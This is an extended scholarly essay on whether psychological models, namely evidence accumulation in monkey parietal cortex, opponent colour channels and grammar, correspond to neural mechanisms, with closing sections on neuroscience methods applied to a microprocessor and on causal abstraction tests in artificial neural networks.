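Weaker motion makes decisions slower and less accurate, while a higher bound makes them slower but more accurate. Both effects are well known in people and monkeys. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023) fitted a version of the model to almost 18,000 decisions by two monkeys. Their version has two running totals, the first of which to reach its bound determines the choice, and an "urgency" term that brings difficult decisions to an end. It described both the choices and the spread of response times well. The two monkeys had nearly the same κ, 13.4 and 13.7, but quite different bounds, 1.03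 and 1.76.

As with memory search, more than one algorithm can fit the data well. In 2008, Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote published a rival model in which each total rises in a straight line, without noise during the decision, at a speed that varies only from one trial to the next. This model fits many of the same data. Behavioural data therefore support accumulation in general, but are much weaker evidence that the total fluctuates randomly on its way to the bound.

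### Ramps and steps in area LIP

Each cell in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), towards the back of the monkey's brain, has a response field, which is a part of the visual scene. Many of these cells fire when the monkey is about to look at something in that field. If one of the two targets is in a cell's field, the cell's firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses that target. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes why researchers took this ramp for the running total itself. The ramp was steeper when the motion was stronger, and firing reached the same level just before the eye movement regardless of motion strength, as if it had hit a bound.

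But these ramps were averages over many trials, and an average can rise gradually even if the firing rate jumps abruptly on every trial. Suppose a cell jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second once on each of four trials, at 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds. Its average rate across the trials rises to 25 after the first jump, then to 30, 35 and 40.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested this possibility on 40 LIP cells whose averages ramped. They fitted two models to each cell's spikes, one with a gradual drift to a bound and one with a single jump at a random time. The stepping model did better for 31 cells. It also better predicted how much responses varied between trials. In the four-trial example, the trials differ most when half of them have jumped and not at all once they all have,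 whereas the spread of a freely drifting total keeps growing.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues, who had built the accumulation account of LIP, objected in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"* (2016). They argued that the comparison was unfair because the drift model had to start at a fixed time, while the stepping model could place its jump anywhere. The monkeys probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of a display that lasted at least 500, and could have started at any point. The researchers also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each worth a different amount of evidence. LIP cells changed their firing by a graded amount after each shape, which a single jump can't explain.

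Better models of single cells didn't end the dispute over whether neural activity ramps or steps. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019) reports that a more flexible ramping model accounted for about as many cells as the stepping model. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* applied a similar comparison to dopamine signals in mice and classified about half the trials as ramps and half as steps. A single trial from one source often contains too little information to distinguish a ramp from a step.

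Recording many cells at once should help, because their noise partly averages out within a single decision. This was difficult in LIP because cells with the same response field don't sit next to each other, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains. With new probes, Steinemann and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP cells together. On single trials the combined activity wandered up and down, and its spread across trials grew with time, as in diffusion. In pure diffusion, the totals at 100 and 400 milliseconds after the start should also have a correlation of √(100/400), or 0.5, and the totals at 300 and 400 milliseconds a correlation of 0.87. The correlations in the recordings closely followed this kind of pattern after the researchers allowed for smoothing.

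This is strong evidence that a group of LIP cells carries a drifting total, and it counts against Brown and Heathcote's noiseless rise as a literal account of these cells' activity. Single cells might still step, because, as Latimer and colleagues had pointed out, if cells step at different times on the same trial, their combined activity will ramp.

### Silencing LIP

The running total of evidence could be present in LIP without the monkey using it there. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area whose cells respond to motion. They measured how well a single cell's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the motion was the same. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. Silencing MT with a drug reduced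 the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 percent, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 percent, which was not statistically significant.

The drug had certainly reached LIP. The researchers saw the cells go quiet, and when the monkeys could freely choose either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. LIP might therefore resemble the speedometer in van Bree's example, which predicts a car's speed very accurately but does nothing to move the car. *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* offers a version of this view in which much of the ramping reflects preparation for the eye movement.

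Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, found an effect that Katz and colleagues could have missed. They silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP in one half of the brain as Katz and colleagues had, and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. All four monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often. In sessions with a clear effect, they were right only about 60 percent of the time when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100 percent when the other target was correct. The bias usually disappeared within 500 trials, although the LIP cells were still silent, so other parts of the brain must have compensated.

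The effect was mainly a bias towards one side, with no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. An area that merely makes one target more attractive could produce the same bias. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that a bias should be expected, because the intact LIP in the other half of the brain still tracks the evidence for both targets. Their results show that LIP normally affects these decisions, but don't establish that it adds up the evidence.

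More silencing experiments of this sort couldn't establish that evidence accumulates in LIP either. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* points out that LIP could influence the choice even if it received a finished total from elsewhere. The paper instead looks in LIP for the steps that come before accumulation, which an area that only received the total would be unlikely to contain, and concludes that accumulation does occur there.

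### A total without a single home

Similar ramps appear in the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, but regions with similar average activity can have different functions. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* found that activity in LIP and the superior colliculus looks alike on average but differs on single trials, and that the mechanism that detects when the total reaches the bound seems to lie beyond LIP. The colliculus also produces a large burst about 150 milliseconds before the eyes move.

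Twelve laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory pooled recordings from 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Each mouse turned a wheel to move a striped patch from the side of a screen to the middle. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) could decode the mouse's choice from more areas than they could decode the patch's starting side. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, thalamus and midbrain, outside the parts of the cortex where most researchers had looked. After controlling for other variables, they found that only about 0.5 percent of cells responded to the patch's side, while activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

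The map gives reason not to conclude that an area makes decisions just because its activity predicts them. It is weaker evidence about where the brain accumulates evidence, because the researchers decoded choices from the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, when many areas may already have received the result. The patch also appeared all at once, so the mice had less reason to add up evidence over time than monkeys watching noisy dots.

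One part of the striatum is a better candidate for the site of evidence accumulation. In a 2018 study of rats that listened to clicks on both sides and chose the side with more, Michael Yartsev and colleagues reported that cells there carry a graded signal of the accumulated evidence. Silencing the region at any point during accumulation impaired the decision. The researchers called it the first known node of a network, so other regions may also be involved.

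None of this refutes the drift-diffusion model, which includes a running total but doesn't specify where the brain keeps it. The search has stalled because researchers were looking for one place, which the model doesn't require. The brain might keep copies of the total in several areas, in which case silencing one area wouldn't change the decision even though that area was keeping a total too. Or it might divide one total among several areas. Silencing areas one at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, but silencing several together might, because copies should protect the decision until the last one is silenced.

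### Pure colours

In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ewald Hering noticed that a colour can look reddish yellow or reddish blue, but not reddish green or yellowish blue. He proposed that vision has two opponent channels, one that signals either red or green and another that signals either blue or yellow. A pure yellow, neither reddish nor greenish, would leave the red-green channel at zero. Psychologists call pure red, green, blue and yellow the unique hues.

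Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich measured these channels in 1955 with a method called hue cancellation. Suppose an observer sees an orange light. The experimenter adds green light until the orange no longer looks reddish, and the amount of green, say 4 units, measures the red signal. The experimenter then starts again with the original orange and adds blue light until it no longer looks yellowish. If that takes 6 units, the yellow signal is 6. Repeating this across the spectrum gives a curve for each channel, and the unique hues are at the points where the curves cross zero.

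Neural evidence soon seemed to support this. In 1966, Russell De Valois and colleagues described cells in the macaque's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Some were excited by red light and inhibited by green, or the reverse, and others responded in opposite ways to yellow and blue. The researchers named the cells after these pairs of colours.

More exact measurements showed that the match fails. The eye has three kinds of cone, most sensitive to long (L), middle (M) or short (S) wavelengths. In 1984, Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie found that most colour-sensitive cells in this nucleus compare either L with M, or S with L and M together. The first comparison gives an axis of colours from pinkish red to bluish green, and the second gives an axis from lavender to lime. Pure blue, green and yellow fall between these axes, so each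 changes the activity of both groups of cells.

Later cells could combine the two signals. De Valois and Karen De Valois proposed a model of this kind in 1993. If *x* is the first signal and *y* the second, suppose the later cells compute

red-green = *x* + 0.5*y*

blue-yellow = *y* − 0.5*x*,

where positive numbers mean red or blue and negative ones mean green or yellow. These weights are only for illustration.

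| *x* | *y* | Red-green | Blue-yellow | Predicted appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Reddish blue (lavender) |
| 0 | −10 | −5 | −10 | Greenish yellow (lime) |
| −10 | 0 | −10 | 5 | Bluish green |
| −5 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | Pure blue |

The scheme works for these four colours but fails at the reddish end of the first axis. With *x* at 10 and *y* at 0, it predicts a distinctly yellowish red, whereas people see something close to pure red. No other fixed weights will help, because a weight that removes blue and yellow from one end of the axis also removes them from the other, which people see as bluish green. The brain must therefore combine the signals in a more complicated way.

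Researchers have looked in the cortex for a neural basis for the unique hues, the red, green, yellow and blue that look unmixed. In 2008, Cleo Stoughton and Bevil Conway reported that colour-sensitive cells in the macaque's temporal lobe favour colours close to these hues. John Mollon replied that the screen might have caused this preference, because it could display those same colours most vividly. In 2016, Conway and other colleagues found that activity across cells in this region reflects how similar colours look. A person could use such activity to judge any hue, but it doesn't single out the four unique ones. In 2017, Lewis Forder and colleagues found that people's brain waves differed between unique hues and the colours in between. But the difference appeared about 230 milliseconds after the colour, which they considered too late to be part of perceiving it, so it might reflect how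 people name or categorise colours.

### Grammar

In "the dog that chased the cats is tired", the verb agrees with "dog", although "cats" is closer. Linguists explain this by grouping words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. "The dog that chased the cats" is one unit, and "dog" determines whether it is singular or plural. Theories of this kind explain a wide range of judgements about which sentences are acceptable in many languages.

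In 2005, David Poeppel and David Embick described two obstacles to finding linguistic structures in the brain. The first, which they called the granularity mismatch problem, is that linguists draw finer distinctions than brain experiments do. A linguist may distinguish between joining two words, making a verb agree with its subject, and moving a question word to the front of a sentence. A typical imaging experiment compares sentences with lists of words, which differ in all three operations as well as in meaning and demands on memory. Even if a brain region responds more to the sentences, a linguist can't tell which operation it performs.

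Finer experiments could reduce this problem, but they wouldn't remove the second one, which Poeppel and Embick called the ontological incommensurability problem. Linguistics uses units such as syllables, noun phrases and clauses, while neuroscience uses units such as dendrites, neurons and columns of cells, and there is no obvious way to match one set to the other. Even a recording of every neuron would leave open what to count as a noun phrase. Researchers studying the fly's compass didn't face this difficulty, because an angle and a position on a ring already have the same structure.

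As a solution, Poeppel and Embick proposed describing language through simpler operations, such as putting items in order or joining two items into one. These are abstract enough to appear in a linguistic theory and simple enough that researchers can ask what neural circuit could perform them. The proposal sets a sensible task for both fields, but the operations linguists choose may not be the ones that circuits perform.

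A 2016 experiment by Nai Ding, Poeppel and colleagues shows how hard it is to know when one has found such a structure. They played Chinese speech at four syllables per second, in which every two syllables formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence. In listeners who knew Chinese, brain activity had rhythms at four, two and one cycles per second, matching the syllables, phrases and sentences. Listeners who didn't know Chinese showed only the syllable rhythm. Since the speech had no pauses between phrases, the slower rhythms may be a direct trace of phrases, but they may also come from properties of individual words. In 2018, Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang produced the same rhythms from a model that represented only what individual words mean and how they are used. Similar words recurred at the same places in each sentence, so the model's activity rose and fell at the phrase and sentence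 rates although it built no phrases.

Others have asked whether grammar has its own brain region. The traditional candidate is Broca's area in the left frontal lobe, where damage often leaves people speaking in short phrases without words like "the" or "is". In 1983, Marcia Linebarger and colleagues found that some of these patients could still judge quite well whether complicated sentences were grammatical, so much of their knowledge of grammar had survived even though they had lost some ability to use it.

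In 2011, Christophe Pallier and colleagues showed people sequences of twelve words that formed phrases of different lengths, from single unrelated words to a complete sentence. Activity in parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes increased with phrase length, even when invented words replaced the meaningful ones, so these parts seemed to respond to structure alone. Cory Shain and colleagues repeated the design in 2024, but first located each participant's language regions separately, because averaging across differently shaped brains can blur neighbouring regions together or exaggerate the differences between them. They found that areas throughout the language network responded to both structure and word meaning.

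Shain's result is good evidence that no large region deals only with syntax, the rules for combining words. It doesn't rule out specialised cells, because the smallest area that imaging can measure contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Evidence from brain damage also suggests that regions differ somewhat in what they do. In 2020, William Matchin and colleagues found that people who leave out grammatical words tend to have frontal damage, while those who misuse them tend to have damage further back, in the temporal lobe.

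### Is the neuroscience just immature?

These failures may have occurred because neuroscientists haven't yet had the right tools. The history of LIP fits this explanation. Two groups disagreed for years about the same kind of single-cell data, and recordings of many cells at once gave them much better evidence. Grammar may need even greater advances because no other animal has human language. Researchers can't routinely record from or silence cells in people as they do in monkeys, so they must rely largely on imaging and on patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

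Colour fits less well. The cells that compare cone signals are among the best understood in the visual system, and decades of more precise measurement have made it clearer that they don't match the unique hues. A defender of Hering's theory can still say that the right cells lie elsewhere in the brain, as several researchers have proposed. But anyone could say this after a failed search, so the defender also needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. One possible prediction is that a group of cells stays at its resting rate for both pure yellow and pure blue, whatever screen the experimenter uses, and that its activity affects how reddish or greenish other colours look.

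### Do the psychological categories need revising?

Psychologists may have divided the mind into the wrong categories. Van Bree notes that some neuroscientists prefer to start from the brain to avoid searching for neural counterparts of such categories.

Evidence from brain damage has led psychologists to revise a category before. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Yet Brenda Milner found that he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised. Psychologists came to distinguish memory for facts and events from memory for skills because one ability survived without the other, not because they had failed to find a place for "memory" in the brain.

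The case for revision is strongest for colour, because the behavioural evidence agrees with the neural evidence. People can easily describe colours as proportions of red, green, blue and yellow, which had seemed to show that these hues are basic. In 2014, Jenny Bosten and Alice Boehm asked one group to do this and another to use teal, purple, orange and lime instead, and the results were largely equivalent. Changing the colour words in the instructions also changed which hue people picked as pure. Conway and two colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should give up Hering's theory altogether. It is fair to reject the claim that vision contains two channels with the unique hues at their ends, but rejecting hue cancellation as well probably goes too far, because it still measures something real about how colours look.

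Decisions may call for a smaller revision. In most of the monkey experiments, choosing a direction and choosing an eye movement are the same thing. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations in parietal cortex*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two by training monkeys to look at a neutral target when they had decided, and to report their decision only later. As the preprint's title indicates, LIP then contained distinct but coordinated representations. If that holds up, LIP doesn't store "the decision" as a single quantity in the same form for every task. Huk, Katz and Yates (2017), in *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area in (the Study of) Decision Making*, describe how the physiology of LIP and ideas about cognition have influenced each other for two decades. This exchange was productive, but it also made it easy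 to interpret any ramp in neural activity as the model's running total of evidence.

In grammar, the doubtful category is syntax, if it is treated as separate from words. Many linguists already reject a sharp division. Knowing the verb "devour" partly means knowing that it needs an object, and on some theories, most of grammar is stored with individual words like this. If those theories are right, we would expect some brain areas to respond to structure and meaning together, as Shain found. But brain regions are weak evidence about which categories are right, because regions and abilities don't match one to one. Imaging could support these theories without giving linguists a reason to abandon phrases.

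### Were the descriptions ever meant to match part by part?

A third reading, which fits Weiskopf's defence of models like ALCOVE, is that nothing has failed, because such models were never meant to specify where their parts are. In *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, he adds the example of Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which has separate stores for speech sounds and for images. Moving a box in Baddeley's diagram doesn't change the theory, whereas moving a part of a clock can stop the clock. Weiskopf compares this to how physicists model water as a continuous fluid to explain waves and as separate particles to explain diffusion, though neither model maps neatly onto the other.

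In the comments on that post, Piccinini repeated his view that such models are sketchy descriptions of mechanisms. He and Craver also allow the parts of a mechanism to be spread out with no clear borders. Weiskopf objected that if any scattered collection of activity can count as a part, saying that psychological models describe mechanisms means very little. His worry is reasonable, but the decision experiments suggest an answer. Even if the total is spread out, it has to drift at a rate that depends on the evidence, and interfering with it has to change choices, so a scattered collection of activity could easily fail to qualify.

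This reading suits the drift-diffusion model best, since that model works equally well with one total or many copies of it. It is harder to apply to Hering, a physiologist who meant his channels as processes in the visual system. Treating them as only a summary of how colours look replaces his theory with a weaker one.

Linguists often intend their grammars to be abstract. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. A grammar in this sense specifies which structures a speaker knows and need not list the steps by which anyone understands a sentence, so neuroscientists have no reason to expect one burst of neural activity for each rule. But listeners work out who did what to whom in a fraction of a second, so some process must recover the sentence's structure, and a theory of that process includes claims about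 the brain. A grammar alone can accurately describe what people know without addressing the implementation problem.

### Fitting behaviour and neural data together

All three readings are easier to test when a psychological model makes numerical predictions about neurons as well as behaviour. Model-based cognitive neuroscience aims to build such models. In *Model-based Cognitive Neuroscience*, Povich presents this approach as the best example of psychologists and neuroscientists working together on one mechanism.

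One method is to put neural recordings into the model. In 2010, Braden Purcell and colleagues used the firing of visual cells in the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct the eyes, as the evidence for an accumulator. They compared several accumulators on how well they predicted both the monkeys' response times and the activity of other cells that fire before eye movements. Some models that could explain the response times didn't predict the activity of these cells. The best models had a gate that blocked weak evidence.

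Another method, which Mack, Preston and Love used to compare exemplar and prototype models, is to calculate a model's hidden quantities and look for them in the brain. Povich describes a study by Davis, Love and Preston that compared ALCOVE with SUSTAIN, a model that groups similar examples into clusters. Both predict how strongly a person should recognise an item and how much she should learn from a mistake. SUSTAIN's predictions for both quantities matched brain activity, but ALCOVE's matched only for learning from mistakes. This is compatible with Mack's result in favour of stored examples, because that comparison didn't include SUSTAIN and imaging can only show which of the tested models fits best.

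A third method, joint modelling, fits behavioural and neural data at once and estimates how closely they are related. Suppose a person's drift rate averages 2 across trials, with a standard deviation of 1, and correlates at 0.8 with a measure of brain activity. On a trial where the activity is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of the drift rate is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, and the standard deviation around that estimate falls to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The response time on that trial then refines the estimate. If the correlation were zero, the brain measure would not change the estimate.

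Even grammar has been matched to neural activity to some extent. In 2017, Matthew Nelson and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of twelve patients as they read sentences one word at a time. They used linguistic theory to count how many words or completed phrases a reader would be holding at each moment. In "ten sad students", the count rises to three, then falls to one when the words join into a phrase. Activity in several language areas rose and fell with this count, and the phrase-based model predicted it better than models based only on how likely each word was to follow the last. Neurons might represent a count like this much more directly than a category like "noun phrase".

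These methods link a model to the brain by correlation, so a model that fits well may still pick out a neural signal that reflects a computation but plays no part in it. To find out whether the signal plays a part, researchers have to intervene, for example by silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), and they can seldom do anything similar to study grammar. Joint models can help researchers choose which signals to intervene on, and can rule out psychological models whose hidden quantities appear nowhere in the recordings.

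## Does complete access to a system reveal what it computes?

Neuroscientists who study monkeys' decisions can record a few hundred cells at once and silence part of one brain area. They could presumably settle more disputes if they could record and change every cell. Researchers already have this kind of access to some computer chips and to artificial neural networks. The access lets them reject many false accounts of what a system computes, but they still need a hypothesis to test, and more than one may pass the tests.

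### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing with acid, photographed the circuit under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this map was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, so Jonas and Kording could read the voltage on every wire during each game. They treated the games as three behaviours.

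Engineers know how this chip works, so it was clear what a good explanation would contain. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. Small stores called registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to this description.

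In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502 chip running three video games. They damaged the simulated chip one transistor at a time, by fixing each in its "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
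| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) All three games run on the same circuits and differ in the program in memory. A transistor could matter to only one game because only that game uses a particular instruction as it starts up. A neuroscientist who found that disabling some of those 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong might wrongly conclude that they specialise in that game.

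The other methods also found patterns that looked meaningful. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", and found transistors whose spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot on the screen. None of the five they showed was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. An algorithm that sorts neurons by their connections divided the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

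Some results were partly right. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, another store for numbers, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors by six patterns, some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers. None of the methods uncovered the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

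### Were the games a fair test?

One objection is that a video game is the wrong behaviour to study, because starting a game involves many operations at once. A good experiment isolates one, as Sternberg did when he changed only the number of digits. Jonas and Kording largely concede this, saying that damaging the processor would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also point out that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement.

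A brain also probably does not resemble a general-purpose chip. A processor can switch to a different job when it receives a new program, while the fly's compass does one job throughout the fly's life. Silencing the compass disrupts that job, so the result is much easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be cautious about generalising from processors to brains, but they note that the chip should be the easier case because it has one kind of component, no randomness and far fewer parts, and they had perfect data. The objection that brains differ from chips seems right about circuits with a fixed function. It is weaker for abilities like the one Sternberg studied, where the same neurons presumably serve many different tasks.

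Jonas and Kording lacked a hypothesis about the chip's parts. They write that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. A comparable hypothesis guided each of the successful searches in owls, flies and dopamine neurons. The microprocessor study is therefore good evidence that researchers shouldn't expect more data alone to produce an explanation, but it doesn't show what they could learn from complete access combined with a precise hypothesis.

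### Testing a hypothesis on an artificial network

Artificial neural networks consist of units, arranged in layers, that take weighted sums of their inputs much as simplified neurons do. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs. Nobody writes an algorithm into the network, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it has learned. In this research, called mechanistic interpretability, they can read the value of every unit on every input and set any unit to any value.

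Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. A causal model here is a set of variables with rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others. An investigator intervenes on a variable by overriding its rule and holding the variable at a chosen value. The simple model passes if every permitted intervention on the detailed model has the effect that the simple model predicts.

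Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we hypothesize that it first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, and it outputs 6. We then run it on 2, 4 and 9, and it outputs 15. Next, we repeat the first run, but replace the activity of the units that we think represent *a* + *b* with their activity from the second run, which should represent 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network will now output 6 + 3 = 9. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

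The table shows three networks that add correctly on every ordinary run. In the first two, the output is the sum of the two units. In the third, it is one-third of that sum.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output after swapping unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a* + *b* | *c* | 9 |
| Second | *a* | *b* + *c* | 7 |
| Third | 2*a* + 2*b* + *c* | *a* + *b* + 2*c* | 10 |

The first network passes this test. The second fails because its first unit holds only *a*. In the third, swapping unit 1 gives 10 and swapping unit 2 gives 11, so neither unit holds *a* + *b* by itself. The two units hold it together, because (2 × unit 1 − unit 2)/3 always equals *a* + *b*. To change that combination from 3 to 6 while leaving *c* at 3, we have to set the units to 15 and 12, and the output is then 27/3 = 9, as the hypothesis predicts.

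In a large network, people can't find the right combination of units by inspection, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds it through training. The method makes many swaps and adjusts a map from the units to the proposed algorithm's variables, so that the network's outputs after the swaps come closer to the algorithm's predictions. The researchers then test the map on new swaps and measure how often the predictions are right, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

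### A theory of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this test to answer the conceptual question of what it takes for a system to implement a computation. Their definition has two steps. First we may translate the system's variables into new ones, provided that the translation loses no information, as when we replaced the third network's two units with *a* + *b* and *c*. Then we may group the new variables and ignore some differences among their values. A system implements a computation if, after these steps, the computation's causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the system. In symbols,

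τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

Here *L* is the detailed model and *H* is the simple one. An intervention *i* on *L* is matched by the intervention ω(*i*) on *H*, and τ translates the states of *L* into states of *H*. In the third network, *i* sets the units to 15 and 12, ω(*i*) sets *a* + *b* to 6, and both sides of the equation give the answer 9.

This is close to Chalmers's account, except that the separate parts no longer have to be physical components. Geiger and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces are alike because both pairs match. A natural algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work on a network trained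 for this task, researchers found no group of units that held the intermediate results. But the algorithm passed the test after a rotation that mixed the units of a layer together.

The theory also suggests when an internal state counts as a representation. Geiger and colleagues require the state to carry information about something, the system to use that information, and the state to be able to misrepresent it. The value for *a* + *b* in the adding networks meets all three conditions. During the swap, this value is 6 although *a* and *b* add up to 3, so the network's answer is too large by 3.

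The definition is not specific to artificial networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability research, lists earlier applications to weather patterns and human brains. But to apply the theory to a brain, neuroscientists must first describe the brain as a causal model, and they lack that kind of knowledge for most psychological abilities.

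### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Geiger and colleagues leave open which translations to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow all of them, a network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer.
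- Every output can result from some pattern in each layer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. Suppose someone claims that our adding network first works out *a* − *b* and then adds 2*b* and *c*, which gives the same total. In the second run *a* − *b* is −2, so putting that value into the first run should produce −2 + 4 + 3 = 5. Even if nothing in the network normally holds *a* − *b*, some pattern of activity makes the network output 5, and the map can send this swap to that pattern. Since each input leaves its own pattern, the map can do the same for every other swap, like a large look-up table. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting particular cases without capturing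 a general rule.

Their experiments show that a computer can learn some of these maps. They used the task with two pairs and compared linear maps, which only take weighted sums of units, with non-linear maps, which were themselves small neural networks. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the intermediate results were available. With a powerful non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were. A non-linear map even scored over 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

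They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the two names to pick one. Only the larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models with random weights with 100 percent accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. A model with random weights cannot complete the sentences, so the map must be performing most of the computation. The same problem arises when a powerful decoder identifies a face from the activity of the eye's light-sensitive cells.

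The experiments also show that such maps are not always easy to find. One rival algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with every map, roughly what guessing would give on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to do better. A map for the language models also had low accuracy when they tested it on names that were not in its training data.

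### Several explanations of one network

Even simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer. Another adding network has three units that hold *a*, *b* and *c*, and it outputs their sum. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3. We can change *a* + *b* from 3 to 6 by adding 1.5 to each of the first two units. The network then answers 9, as it should if it adds *a* and *b* first. We can also change *b* + *c* from 5 to 13 by adding 4 to each of the last two units. The network then answers 14, as it should if it adds *b* and *c* first. Both hypotheses pass with linear maps, though a more natural description is that the network adds all three numbers in one step.

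Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts systematically. They trained a network with two inner layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects its inputs to its output. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function correctly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its units as logic gates consistent with the units' activity.

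Méloux and colleagues also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. Several algorithms compute "exclusive or". One checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the units that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

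Larger networks made the problem worse. As the number of units per layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

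These numbers exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a network could contain two copies of an algorithm, just as a monkey's brain might keep several copies of its running total of evidence. And if a circuit works without the rest of the network, it can perform the computation, but the intact network may not rely on it. The finding that two different algorithms passed every swap in the same network is more serious.

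### An old problem in a stronger form

The clock in the triviality arguments counted as two different automata because we could label its positions however we liked. Chalmers added two conditions to prevent this. Causal abstraction meets both, because swaps test what would have happened under other circumstances and the translated variables are separate from one another. Yet Sutter's theorem still holds, and Geiger and colleagues call it an even stronger triviality argument. A neuroscientist who matches variables to groups of neurons has some protection, but she loses much of it if she counts arbitrary combinations of neurons as parts.

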